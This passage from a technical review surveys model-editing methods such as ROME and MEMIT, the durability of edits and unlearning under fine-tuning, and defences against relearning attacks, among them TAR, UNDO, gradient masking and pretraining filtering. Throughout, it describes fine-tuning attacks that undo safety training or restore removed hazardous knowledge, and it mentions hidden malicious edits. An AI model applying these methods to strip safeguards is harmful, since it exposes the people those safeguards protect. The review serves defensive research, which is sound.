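Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing (ROME). It treats $W$, the second matrix of an MLP layer, as a store of key-value pairs. The key $k$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of a subject's name, and the value $v = Wk$ is what the layer then adds to the residual stream. (Vectors are columns here, so $W$ is the transpose of $W_{\text{out}}$.) To make the key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$, ROME replaces $W$ with

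$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

$C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over the keys already in use, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, the edited matrix has the lowest total squared error on the existing pairs. They computed $k_*$ by averaging activations over short random texts that end with the subject's name, then searched for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer.

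The two items from the earlier example of relearning can serve as keys. Suppose (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both return 1, so the weights are (1, 0.5), and the edit should make the first key return −1. Changing only the first weight would give (−1, 0.5), and the second key would then return −0.2. In ROME's formula, $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1, −0.75) and $\Lambda$ is −2, so the new weights are

$$(1,\ 0.5) - 2\,(1,\ -0.75) = (-1,\ 2).$$

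The first key now returns −1 and the second still returns 1. A real layer holds far more pairs than it has dimensions, so it can't protect all of them this well.

The edit removes the old answer from this matrix. If the first key had originally returned 5, the weights would have been (5, −2.5), and the edit would still have changed them to (−1, 2). The edited weights are the same whatever the old answer was, which meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. But this holds only for one key in one layer. Other layers may hold the same fact, and other wordings may retrieve it through different keys. Researchers have found supposedly deleted facts in the intermediate layers of edited models.

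ROME writes one fact at a time. For thousands of facts, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT, which changes a matrix by

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ holds the differences between the new values and the current outputs, and $C_0$ corresponds to $C$, multiplied by a factor that sets how much the old pairs count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds a least-squares compromise between new and old pairs. If the old and new pairs count equally in the example, MEMIT moves the first output only from 1 to 0. If the old answer had been 5, the output would be 2, so a compromise can leave a trace of the old answer in the matrix.

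MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers. Meng and colleagues used it to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The edited model answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and 89.7% when the questions were rephrased. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave 21.0%, because later edits damaged earlier ones. MEMIT has the same problem when it makes many edits in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but that catastrophic forgetting set in after about 1,400 edits.

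### Edits and pretrained facts under the same fine-tuning

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) retained 50 edited facts and 100 facts learned in pretraining. They edited the model with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, or MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, other facts, film review classification or instruction following. They removed training texts that shared content words with the tested facts, so that fine-tuning would not re-teach or contradict those facts.

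The model's recall of pretrained facts fell from 100% to about 80% after editing and stayed there during fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the model generally lost more of the edited facts than the pretrained ones, but the amount depended on the editing method and the new task. ROME and MEMIT edits lasted worst when the model was trained on web text, classification or instructions. ROME edits lasted best when the new task was learning other facts in the same sentence format. On every other task, MALMEN edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts. A small test with Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

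Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a larger comparison with 254 combinations of model, data, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows the percentage of successful edits when they wrote 1,000 facts from a question-answering dataset into the model, then fine-tuned it on commonsense questions. AlphaEdit is a variant of ROME and MEMIT that limits changes to directions the model's existing knowledge hardly uses.

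| Editing method | Model | After editing | After LoRA fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 2 7B | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning left almost every edit in GPT-J intact but removed most of those in Llama 2. A developer therefore can't count on fine-tuning to remove a malicious edit hidden in a public model, or on a useful correction to survive it. MEND also uses a second network to calculate the change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model tested, fine-tuning with DoRA (a relative of LoRA) lowered the success rate of MEND edits from 82.2% to 63.4%.

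Some of the paper's figures contradict each other, so only the large differences are safe to rely on. In one GPT-J run, for example, the success rate fell by 66 points, yet the count of successful edits that later failed is zero.

### Which layers the fine-tuning changes

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned only part of Llama 2 after 100 AlphaEdit edits. The success rate of the edits fell from 96% to 66% when they trained only the edited layers, and to 72% when they trained only the other layers. In the second case, the matrices that held the edits had not changed, but the model no longer showed many of the edits. Fine-tuning can therefore suppress an edit without erasing it from the weights, just as unlearning can suppress a fact.

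The small example suggests how this can happen. Suppose training in earlier layers turns the first key slightly, from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.28). The original weights (1, 0.5) would return 1.10, close to the old answer of 1. The edited weights (−1, 2) return −0.40 instead of −1, so 60% of the new answer is lost. The edited weights have to return opposite answers for two similar keys, which makes them much more sensitive to small changes in the keys. This is only one possible cause, since training in later layers can also change how the model uses the edited output.

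The paper concludes that training some layers removes more edits than training all of them, but this is doubtful. The all-layer success rates in this comparison, 98% for 100 edits and 90.55% for 1,000, are identical to those it reports elsewhere for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. Its DoRA results for Llama 2 are 61% and 56.9%, lower than the results of training either group of layers alone.

Wen and Zhang found that edited facts survive further training better when the trained layers are far from the edit. They put an edit in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and then trained only the layers beyond a chosen point. Edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones when the researchers trained only the layers after 40. With the edit in layer 10, training a block of five layers did the most harm to the edit when the block was centred on that layer. Pretrained facts were about equally durable wherever the training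 took place, perhaps because the model stores them across many layers. With some layers frozen, the model needs more training to learn the new task.

### A lost edit and a returned fact

A model can lose an edit without returning to its original answer. Almost any large enough change to the weights can break an edit, but restoring the original fact requires moving them in a particular direction. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the activations much more than editing had, and in a direction almost at right angles to the edit. By contrast, in the small networks that Kodama and colleagues studied, later training moved the weights back along the line of the original unlearning.

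This difference may also explain two results about rarely used directions that seem to conflict. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning lasted longer when it avoided the directions in which activations vary most. AlphaEdit also puts its changes in rarely used directions, yet its edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite these directions freely because they hardly affect the loss. A random disturbance there doesn't undo unlearning, since it won't rebuild the missing fact, but it can destroy the new answer that an edit put in.

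Wen and Zhang tracked a model's outputs after fine-tuning removed an edit. They edited GPT-2 XL to output Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, which raised the probability of "Apple" to 99.2%. After two passes of fine-tuning on web text, the most likely answers were Intel at 24.7%, Nokia at 14.7% and Google at 8%. Microsoft, the original answer, never returned to the top three. Across all 50 ROME edits, the original answer usually stayed unlikely, and the model's output was something else of the same kind. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the old fact well.

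The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the fine-tuning was unrelated to the edited facts. *Beyond Forgetting* found that related data could restore knowledge when unrelated data did not. A stricter test would retrain the edited model on the original answers to some of the edited facts and check whether the original answers to the others also return.

The main results from Cheng and colleagues measure only whether the edit succeeds. On CounterFact, one of their two datasets, an edit succeeds if the model prefers the new answer to the original, so the results also give some information about the original answer. Llama 2 preferred the new answer for 20% of the facts before editing and for 100% after AlphaEdit. Full fine-tuning lowered this to 48%, undoing about two thirds of the shift. In GPT-2 XL the figure fell to 19%, so the model preferred the original answer to the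 edited one for about four facts in five. A third answer could still have been more likely than either. Of three lost edits that the paper describes in detail, one reverted to the original answer and two changed to something else.

### The claim that models spring back

Developers usually add safety training after pretraining, and later fine-tuning can undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens because models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They called this tendency elasticity.

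The argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives a token the probability $p$ can store it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower training loss means a shorter file. Ji and colleagues imagine one model compressing three datasets together, a very large one from pretraining ($D_1$), a small one from alignment ($D_2$) and a smaller new one ($D_3$). The model can't store everything, so it learns the frequencies in the combined data:

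$$p^{D} = \frac{|D_1|\,p^{D_1} + |D_2|\,p^{D_2} + |D_3|\,p^{D_3}}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}.$$

According to their theorem, if $D_1$ is $k$ times as large as $D_2$, then as $D_3$ grows, the fit to $D_2$ changes about $k$ times as fast as the fit to $D_1$, apart from a constant factor. With a million pretraining examples and a thousand alignment examples, the fit to the alignment data would change about a thousand times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

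The theorem treats all the training data as one mixture, so it ignores the order of training. Taken literally, it implies that adding a thousand alignment examples to a million others would barely have changed the model in the first place. It also describes a loss of fit to the alignment data, which is not the same as a return to pretrained behaviour.

Even the direction of the change is unclear. The paper defines its measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a larger value should mean better compression, but its text describes a larger value as worse. Adding unrelated data makes the combined frequencies more even, which can improve the average fit to a small dataset that has little in common with the large one. The evidence that the small dataset is more sensitive is therefore stronger than the evidence that its fit gets worse.

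### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested whether alignment is harder to learn than to undo. They saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B and one set of instructions, it was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, but some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions use different texts, so the backward loss may be lower simply because an early model's answers are easier to predict.

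In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether stronger alignment reverses faster. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster, then levelled off and ended lower. In experiments with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the initial drop was faster in larger models. It was also faster in later TinyLlama checkpoints, which had trained on more data but also for longer.

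The drop also occurred when they taught the negative style before the positive one, so it doesn't depend on which behaviour comes first. But each of these runs trained the model directly on the opposite behaviour, which would change its answers even without any pull toward pretraining. Fine-tuning on neutral data would better test whether models return to pretrained behaviour by themselves. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, argues that the examples that differ most from the aligned model's own predictions are the most likely to trigger the reversal.

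Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the reversal without referring to the amount of pretraining data. They split the effect of a training step into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current predictions. In their simplest case, the rebound force on one token is

$$-S\sum_i \pi_+(i)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i \pi_-(i)^2.$$

$S$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. $\pi_+(i)$ is the probability of token $i$ among aligned answers, and $\pi_-(i)$ is its probability among non-aligned answers. Suppose $S$ is 0.9 and the non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every aligned answer starts with the same token, such as the first word of a stock refusal, the rebound force is −0.89. If the aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only −0.08. Training on a narrow set of replies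 should therefore produce alignment that is easier to reverse. Huang and colleagues compared more and less varied data and report results that fit this prediction.

The force also works in the other direction, so a strongly misaligned model tends to move back too. This could explain the reversed-order result from Ji and colleagues. But a high $S$ doesn't guarantee a faster fall, because the full formula multiplies both forces by $S(1-S)$, which is small when $S$ is close to 0 or 1.

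Huang and colleagues also found that a model that has lost its alignment relearns it faster than it first learned it. A model that had fully returned to its pretrained state would not relearn faster, so some of the alignment must have remained in the weights, much as unlearned facts do.

### Amount of data, order and size of change

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, so comparing it with later training can't separate the effects of amount and order. Order alone would favour late training, as in the running average used earlier to illustrate slow learning, where recent observations count for more than old ones. Pretrained facts last anyway, which suggests that the amount or variety of their training matters. Wen and Zhang favour variety as the explanation, since pretraining presents a fact in many different sentences while an edit usually relies on one. Two of three unlearning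 methods also removed the invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught by fine-tuning more easily than pretrained facts. Neither study compared the same facts taught early and late with equal repetition, so the role of order remains an open question.

An answer's probability right after training doesn't predict how long it lasts. Just after editing with ROME, the edited answers had probabilities above 99%, compared with about 60% for the pretrained ones, but they disappeared sooner. How far an edit moves the activations may matter more. Cheng and colleagues found that edits that survived had moved them further than edits that didn't, though they compared only 20 of each kind. A large change in the weights isn't enough to protect an edit. In the small example, ROME moved the weights by more than twice their original length, and rotating the key vector slightly still removed most of the effect.

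Spreading an edit over several layers isn't enough to make it last either. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, MEMIT and MALMEN each changed six layers. MALMEN's edits were often as durable as pretrained facts, but MEMIT's lasted less well than ROME's single-layer edits. MEMIT may have been at a disadvantage because it wrote ten facts at once.

Consolidation is a misleading name for this persistence. In the brain, a memory becomes more stable after the event, as replay gradually builds it into the neocortex. An edit doesn't change until someone trains the model again, and unrelated training usually weakens it. A few edits that failed at first began to work after fine-tuning, but Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the loss of other edits that had been interfering with them. Pretraining is closer to consolidation because it mixes each fact with a lot of other material, as interleaved learning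 does. But pretrained facts last because of how the model learned them, and no later process makes them more stable.

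## Methods meant to make removal last

Pretrained facts survive a lot of later training, and ordinary unlearning starts from the weights that hold them. Lee and colleagues tested how much those starting weights matter by training two models to behave alike, only one of which had ever learned the unwanted knowledge.

### The same outputs from different weights

Lee and colleagues trained two students on the same texts to copy the outputs of an English-only oracle. One started as a bilingual model and the other started from random weights. Both ended up almost indistinguishable from the oracle on Korean and English text. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates to find the fastest recovery. The bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the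 oracle. Arithmetic models showed the same pattern when retrained on multiplication and division.

The two students had the same architecture and training, and nearly the same outputs. Only their starting weights differed, so those weights must have caused the fast relearning.

A network with two weights in a row shows how this can happen. Its output is $y = b\,a\,x$, where $a$ produces an internal feature and $b$ uses it. Suppose unlearning sets $b$ to zero. The output is then zero whatever $a$ is, and more training toward an output of zero would never change $a$. Now an attacker takes one gradient step of size $\epsilon$ to teach the network the output $t$ for the input 1. The step changes $b$ by $\epsilon a t$, so the output becomes

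$$y = \epsilon\, a^2\, t.$$

This is 100 times as large when $a$ is 1 as when $a$ is 0.1. The two networks behaved identically before the attack, but one of them already had the feature needed to produce the answer.

### Copying an unlearned model into damaged weights

Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs. A developer rarely has an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They removed Korean, or multiplication and division, from the teachers with gradient difference, entropy maximization or RMU, then distilled each teacher into a student with random weights. The students relearned the removed skills more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as an oracle. A student is limited by its teacher's outputs, and RMU, which had separated the unwanted arithmetic skills from the wanted ones least well, also gave the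 weakest result on arithmetic.

This procedure takes as many training steps as pretraining. To make it cheaper, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which keeps part of the old weights:

1. Unlearn the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method. The result serves as the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights by shrinking them and adding noise.
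3. Distill the teacher into the damaged copy until the copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The formula for the damage is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind that developers use to initialize a new network. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. With $\beta = 0$ the weights only shrink, as in the forgetting that Stone and Jupp analysed, although the later distillation takes UNDO outside their theorem. In the two-weight network, $\alpha = 0.6$ would reduce $a$ from 1 to 0.4, and an attacker's first step would achieve only 16% as much. Distillation could build $a$ up again if a retained skill also needed it.

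Damaging the model more slowed relearning but lengthened distillation. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped, while the arithmetic skills needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than the shrinkage. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. UNDO's compute is in addition to that of the original pretraining, which the developer has already completed.

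The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and had enough compute to distill on only 300 million. That was too little to repair much damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU, while the repaired one scored 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% at 0.35, and 25% (chance) at 0.6, so they used 0.25. UNDO still slowed the relearning of biology and cybersecurity, but other methods did about as well when the comparison included the loss of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues expect that a developer with more compute and the original training data would get better results, but nobody has yet shown this.

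The experiments suggest that durable removal may inherently require a lot of compute. The weights behind an unwanted skill also support other skills, so a method has to damage and rebuild a large part of the network, and the compute needed grows with the amount it rebuilds. Damaging the weights does not guarantee durable removal, since a lightly damaged model can keep enough of the old structure to relearn the skill quickly.

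Developers who already distill large models into cheaper ones could apply unlearning to the teacher first at little extra cost. This would work only if the student started from fresh weights. A student made by cutting parts out of the teacher would inherit some of the structure that speeds up relearning.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) makes the attack part of the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began with a model that had already unlearned a hazardous subject. At each step they simulated a fine-tuning attack on it, measured how much the attack had achieved, and adjusted the weights from before the attack so that the next one would achieve less:

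$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still uncertain about the hazardous text, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves the model's other capabilities. Computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues approximated it by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original weights.

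The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ affected how long the model resisted the attack. A model rewarded for giving the hazardous text a low probability after the attack learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack proceeded normally. Rewarding high entropy instead blocked the simulated attack for its whole length.

They then attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%, and on the unrelated parts of MMLU.

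| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | RMU, after attack | MMLU, original model | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR held up far better than RMU on average, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7 to 13 points. It also failed against some attacks, which matters because an attacker can try many methods and needs only one to work. Tamirisa and colleagues found the defence less reliable against low-rank adapters and against some learning rates that differed from those in the simulated attacks.

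Later work has been sceptical of such defences. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* used several case studies to warn against relying too heavily on them. Lee and colleagues could not find settings for TAR that preserved enough of the model's other abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a related method meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and found both vulnerable to simple attacks.

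### Flattening the loss around the unlearned weights

Simulating whole attacks is expensive. A cheaper defence considers only small changes to the weights. In 2025, Chongyu Fan and colleagues applied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to unlearning, which minimizes the worst loss within a short distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta).$$

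The unlearned model should still fail on the forget set after any small perturbation. The hope is that fine-tuning will then recover the removed knowledge slowly.

However, fine-tuning can leave this protected region almost immediately. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the Adam optimizer changes each weight by roughly $10^{-5}$ in its first step. For a model with 100 million weights, the total distance is $10^{-5}\sqrt{10^8} = 0.1$. Lee and colleagues tried radii $\rho$ from 0.001 to 0.1, so one such step would reach or pass the edge of the region for every radius they tried. The loss may stay flat beyond the edge, but the training objective does not require it.

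In their language and arithmetic tests, SAM lost much of its effect after 500 steps of relearning, as did the method by Rosati and colleagues that adds noise to representations of harmful text. On WMDP, the noise method withstood some attacks but was much weaker when the attacker shrank the weights slightly before fine-tuning.

### A high score that relearning undoes

Recent methods have become much better at ordinary unlearning tests, but this hasn't necessarily made them more durable. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, trained a low-rank adapter that alternates between repair and forgetting. It takes three steps on the retain set, then one forgetting step, and it gives the retain set more weight whenever performance there drops too far. The forgetting loss for each token is

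$$\max\big(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p)\big),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\tau$ is 0.7. Training leaves a token alone once the model is uncertain enough. With a vocabulary of 128,000, that means about as uncertain as an even choice among 3,800 tokens.

BLADE did very well on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. It had a composite score of at least 0.80 on Llama-3.2-1B and resisted rephrased questions and adversarial prompts. The score combines knowledge of the retained material with failure to reproduce the forgotten answers. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over the forget set. BLADE's composite score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU, the strongest competing method. The researchers suggest that this happens because unlearning stops as soon as the model has forgotten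 enough, leaving no safety margin.

The attack used the forgotten answers and a single random seed, and no oracle was put through the same attack to show how much of the drop came from learning the answers afresh. Before the attack, a model retrained without the forgotten authors scored only 0.66 to 0.68, well below BLADE, because it could still guess some answers or produce similar wording. When asked the gender of one forgotten author, BLADE produced meaningless fragments of words. A model can therefore score higher by giving worse answers than one that never learned the facts, which takes active suppression.

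Switching the adapter off restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage, but if a developer published the adapter separately from the base weights, anyone could recover the removed knowledge without any training.

### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

Finding where a trained model stores its knowledge of a subject is hard, but a developer can choose the place before training begins. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which steers what a model learns from chosen data into a chosen part of the network, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined the idea into selective gradient masking.

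They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology, then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. The treatment of each article depended on its label:

- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, so the model learned to manage without them.
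- The remaining articles trained the whole network normally.

After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero. The 2024 version of gradient routing instead blocked gradients at the activations, which disturbed learning elsewhere and let some of the unwanted knowledge into other weights.

The main advantage over filtering is that the labels don't have to be perfect. With filtering, a model learns from every document the filter misses. But once the reserved units have begun to specialize in biology, an unlabelled passage about biology tends to activate them and train them further. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted language. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so those 144 million tokens trained the whole network. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only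 as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so the equivalent of about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though these are tiny by current standards.

To test whether the removal lasted, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until each model predicted biology as well as one trained on everything. They compared selective gradient masking with RMU and two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

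| Method | Steps to restore biology | Biology tokens to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Restoring biology knowledge after masking or strict filtering therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, compared with less than a tenth after RMU.

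Masking made training 5% to 6% less efficient, so the model was slightly worse at everything else. This explains part of the masked model's small lead over the weakly filtered one. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that its general performance matched the masked model's, the two relearned at the same pace in the later stages. The models were also too small for WMDP, so the only evidence is how well they predicted text. The developer also has to choose the subject before pretraining. If a different subject turns out to be dangerous, the model has no part reserved for it that the developer can delete.

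### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering produces something close to an oracle directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To find that text, they had a language model extract keywords from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology. They then ran a small classifier on any training document with at least two of the keywords to determine whether its content was hazardous. Over 90% of documents had fewer than two keywords and needed no further review, so filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

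Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of hazardous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They scored the models on cleaned-up versions of WMDP, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains an adapter to turn a model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions.

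This looks more durable than the removal in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, where the attack used 92 million tokens, but the two attacks differ greatly in size relative to the data removed. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter took out more than 40 billion tokens, although many of these were harmless. The attack on the filtered model put back less than 1% of that amount, compared with about two thirds in the Wikipedia experiment.

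O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. A determined group with its own experts might still be able to produce such data.

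Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a tendency such as rudeness can arise from many sources, while precise facts come from a small share of documents. They also added false information about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often improved the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by helping them guess.

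### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model trained with any of these methods can still be given the removed information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with selective gradient masking.

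Circuit breaking did better when the prompt contained the answer. It disrupts how the model processes the subject, so the model often failed even with that help. Combining it with filtering defended against fine-tuning alone and against supplying the abstract alone. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, because fine-tuning removed the suppression and the abstract provided the missing facts.

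A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. How much this matters depends on what that person could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could also read it themselves. A company that keeps its weights private can even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied information, by offering a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a restricted database only for trusted biologists.

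### One scale for all the methods

Raw step counts from different experiments are not comparable, because the models, data and learning rates differ. A better measure is the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{training needed to restore the knowledge}}{\text{training an oracle needs to reach the same level}}.$$

A value near 0 means that the knowledge was barely removed, and a value of 1 means that the model's earlier training gives the attacker no advantage. For the first three rows, the table uses the strictly filtered Wikipedia model as the oracle, although its training data probably included some biology in other articles.

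| Method | Relearning test | $R$ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Biology, small Wikipedia model | 0.14 | Little extra training |
| Weak filter | The same | 0.92 | Loss of the biology articles |
| Selective gradient masking | The same | 1.0 | 5% to 6% of training compute |
| Distillation into random weights | Korean or arithmetic, 500 steps | Close to 1 at best | As many steps as pretraining |
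| UNDO, strongest setting | The same | About 1 | 60% to 80% of retraining |
| Loss flattening | The same | Below 1 | Extra computation at each unlearning step |
| TAR | Up to 26 attacks on WMDP | Unknown | 7 to 13 points on MMLU |
| BLADE | One pass through the forget set | Unknown | Up to twice the time of most rivals |
| Filtering, 6.9 billion weights | Hazardous biology, 10,000 steps | Near 1 by design | Under 1% of compute, up to 9% of documents |

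The unknown entries are for tests that had no oracle. The tests of MCU on language models also lacked one, and tests of the methods that move weights a long way have included an oracle only for image classifiers.

A high ratio doesn't prove removal either. TAR could in principle push $R$ above 1 with the knowledge still in the weights, because it is designed to obstruct fine-tuning. The ratios are therefore most informative for methods that never put the knowledge into the published weights, or that rebuilt those weights from a teacher's outputs. All the methods with a ratio near 1 belong to one of these two groups.

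### What developers have disclosed

Filtering is the method large developers had publicly adopted by the end of 2025. O'Brien and colleagues list statements in which OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others say they filter harmful content from pretraining data. In those statements, no company explained precisely what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. A few months later, Shilov and colleagues described the practice as increasingly common.

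An imperfect filter can be set to miss fewer hazardous documents, but it will then discard more useful ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents only if more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it filters its data unless the company also reports how many hazardous documents its filter misses and how many useful ones it discards.

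*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that the leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested what their models could do with their safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally did not publish figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

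## Where the comparison with brain memory holds and where it fails

Complementary learning systems theory makes several claims, and a transformer can match some but not others. The claim about interference carries over best. McClelland and colleagues demonstrated it in small artificial networks trained by gradient descent, as transformers are, so it applies more directly to a transformer than to the brain.

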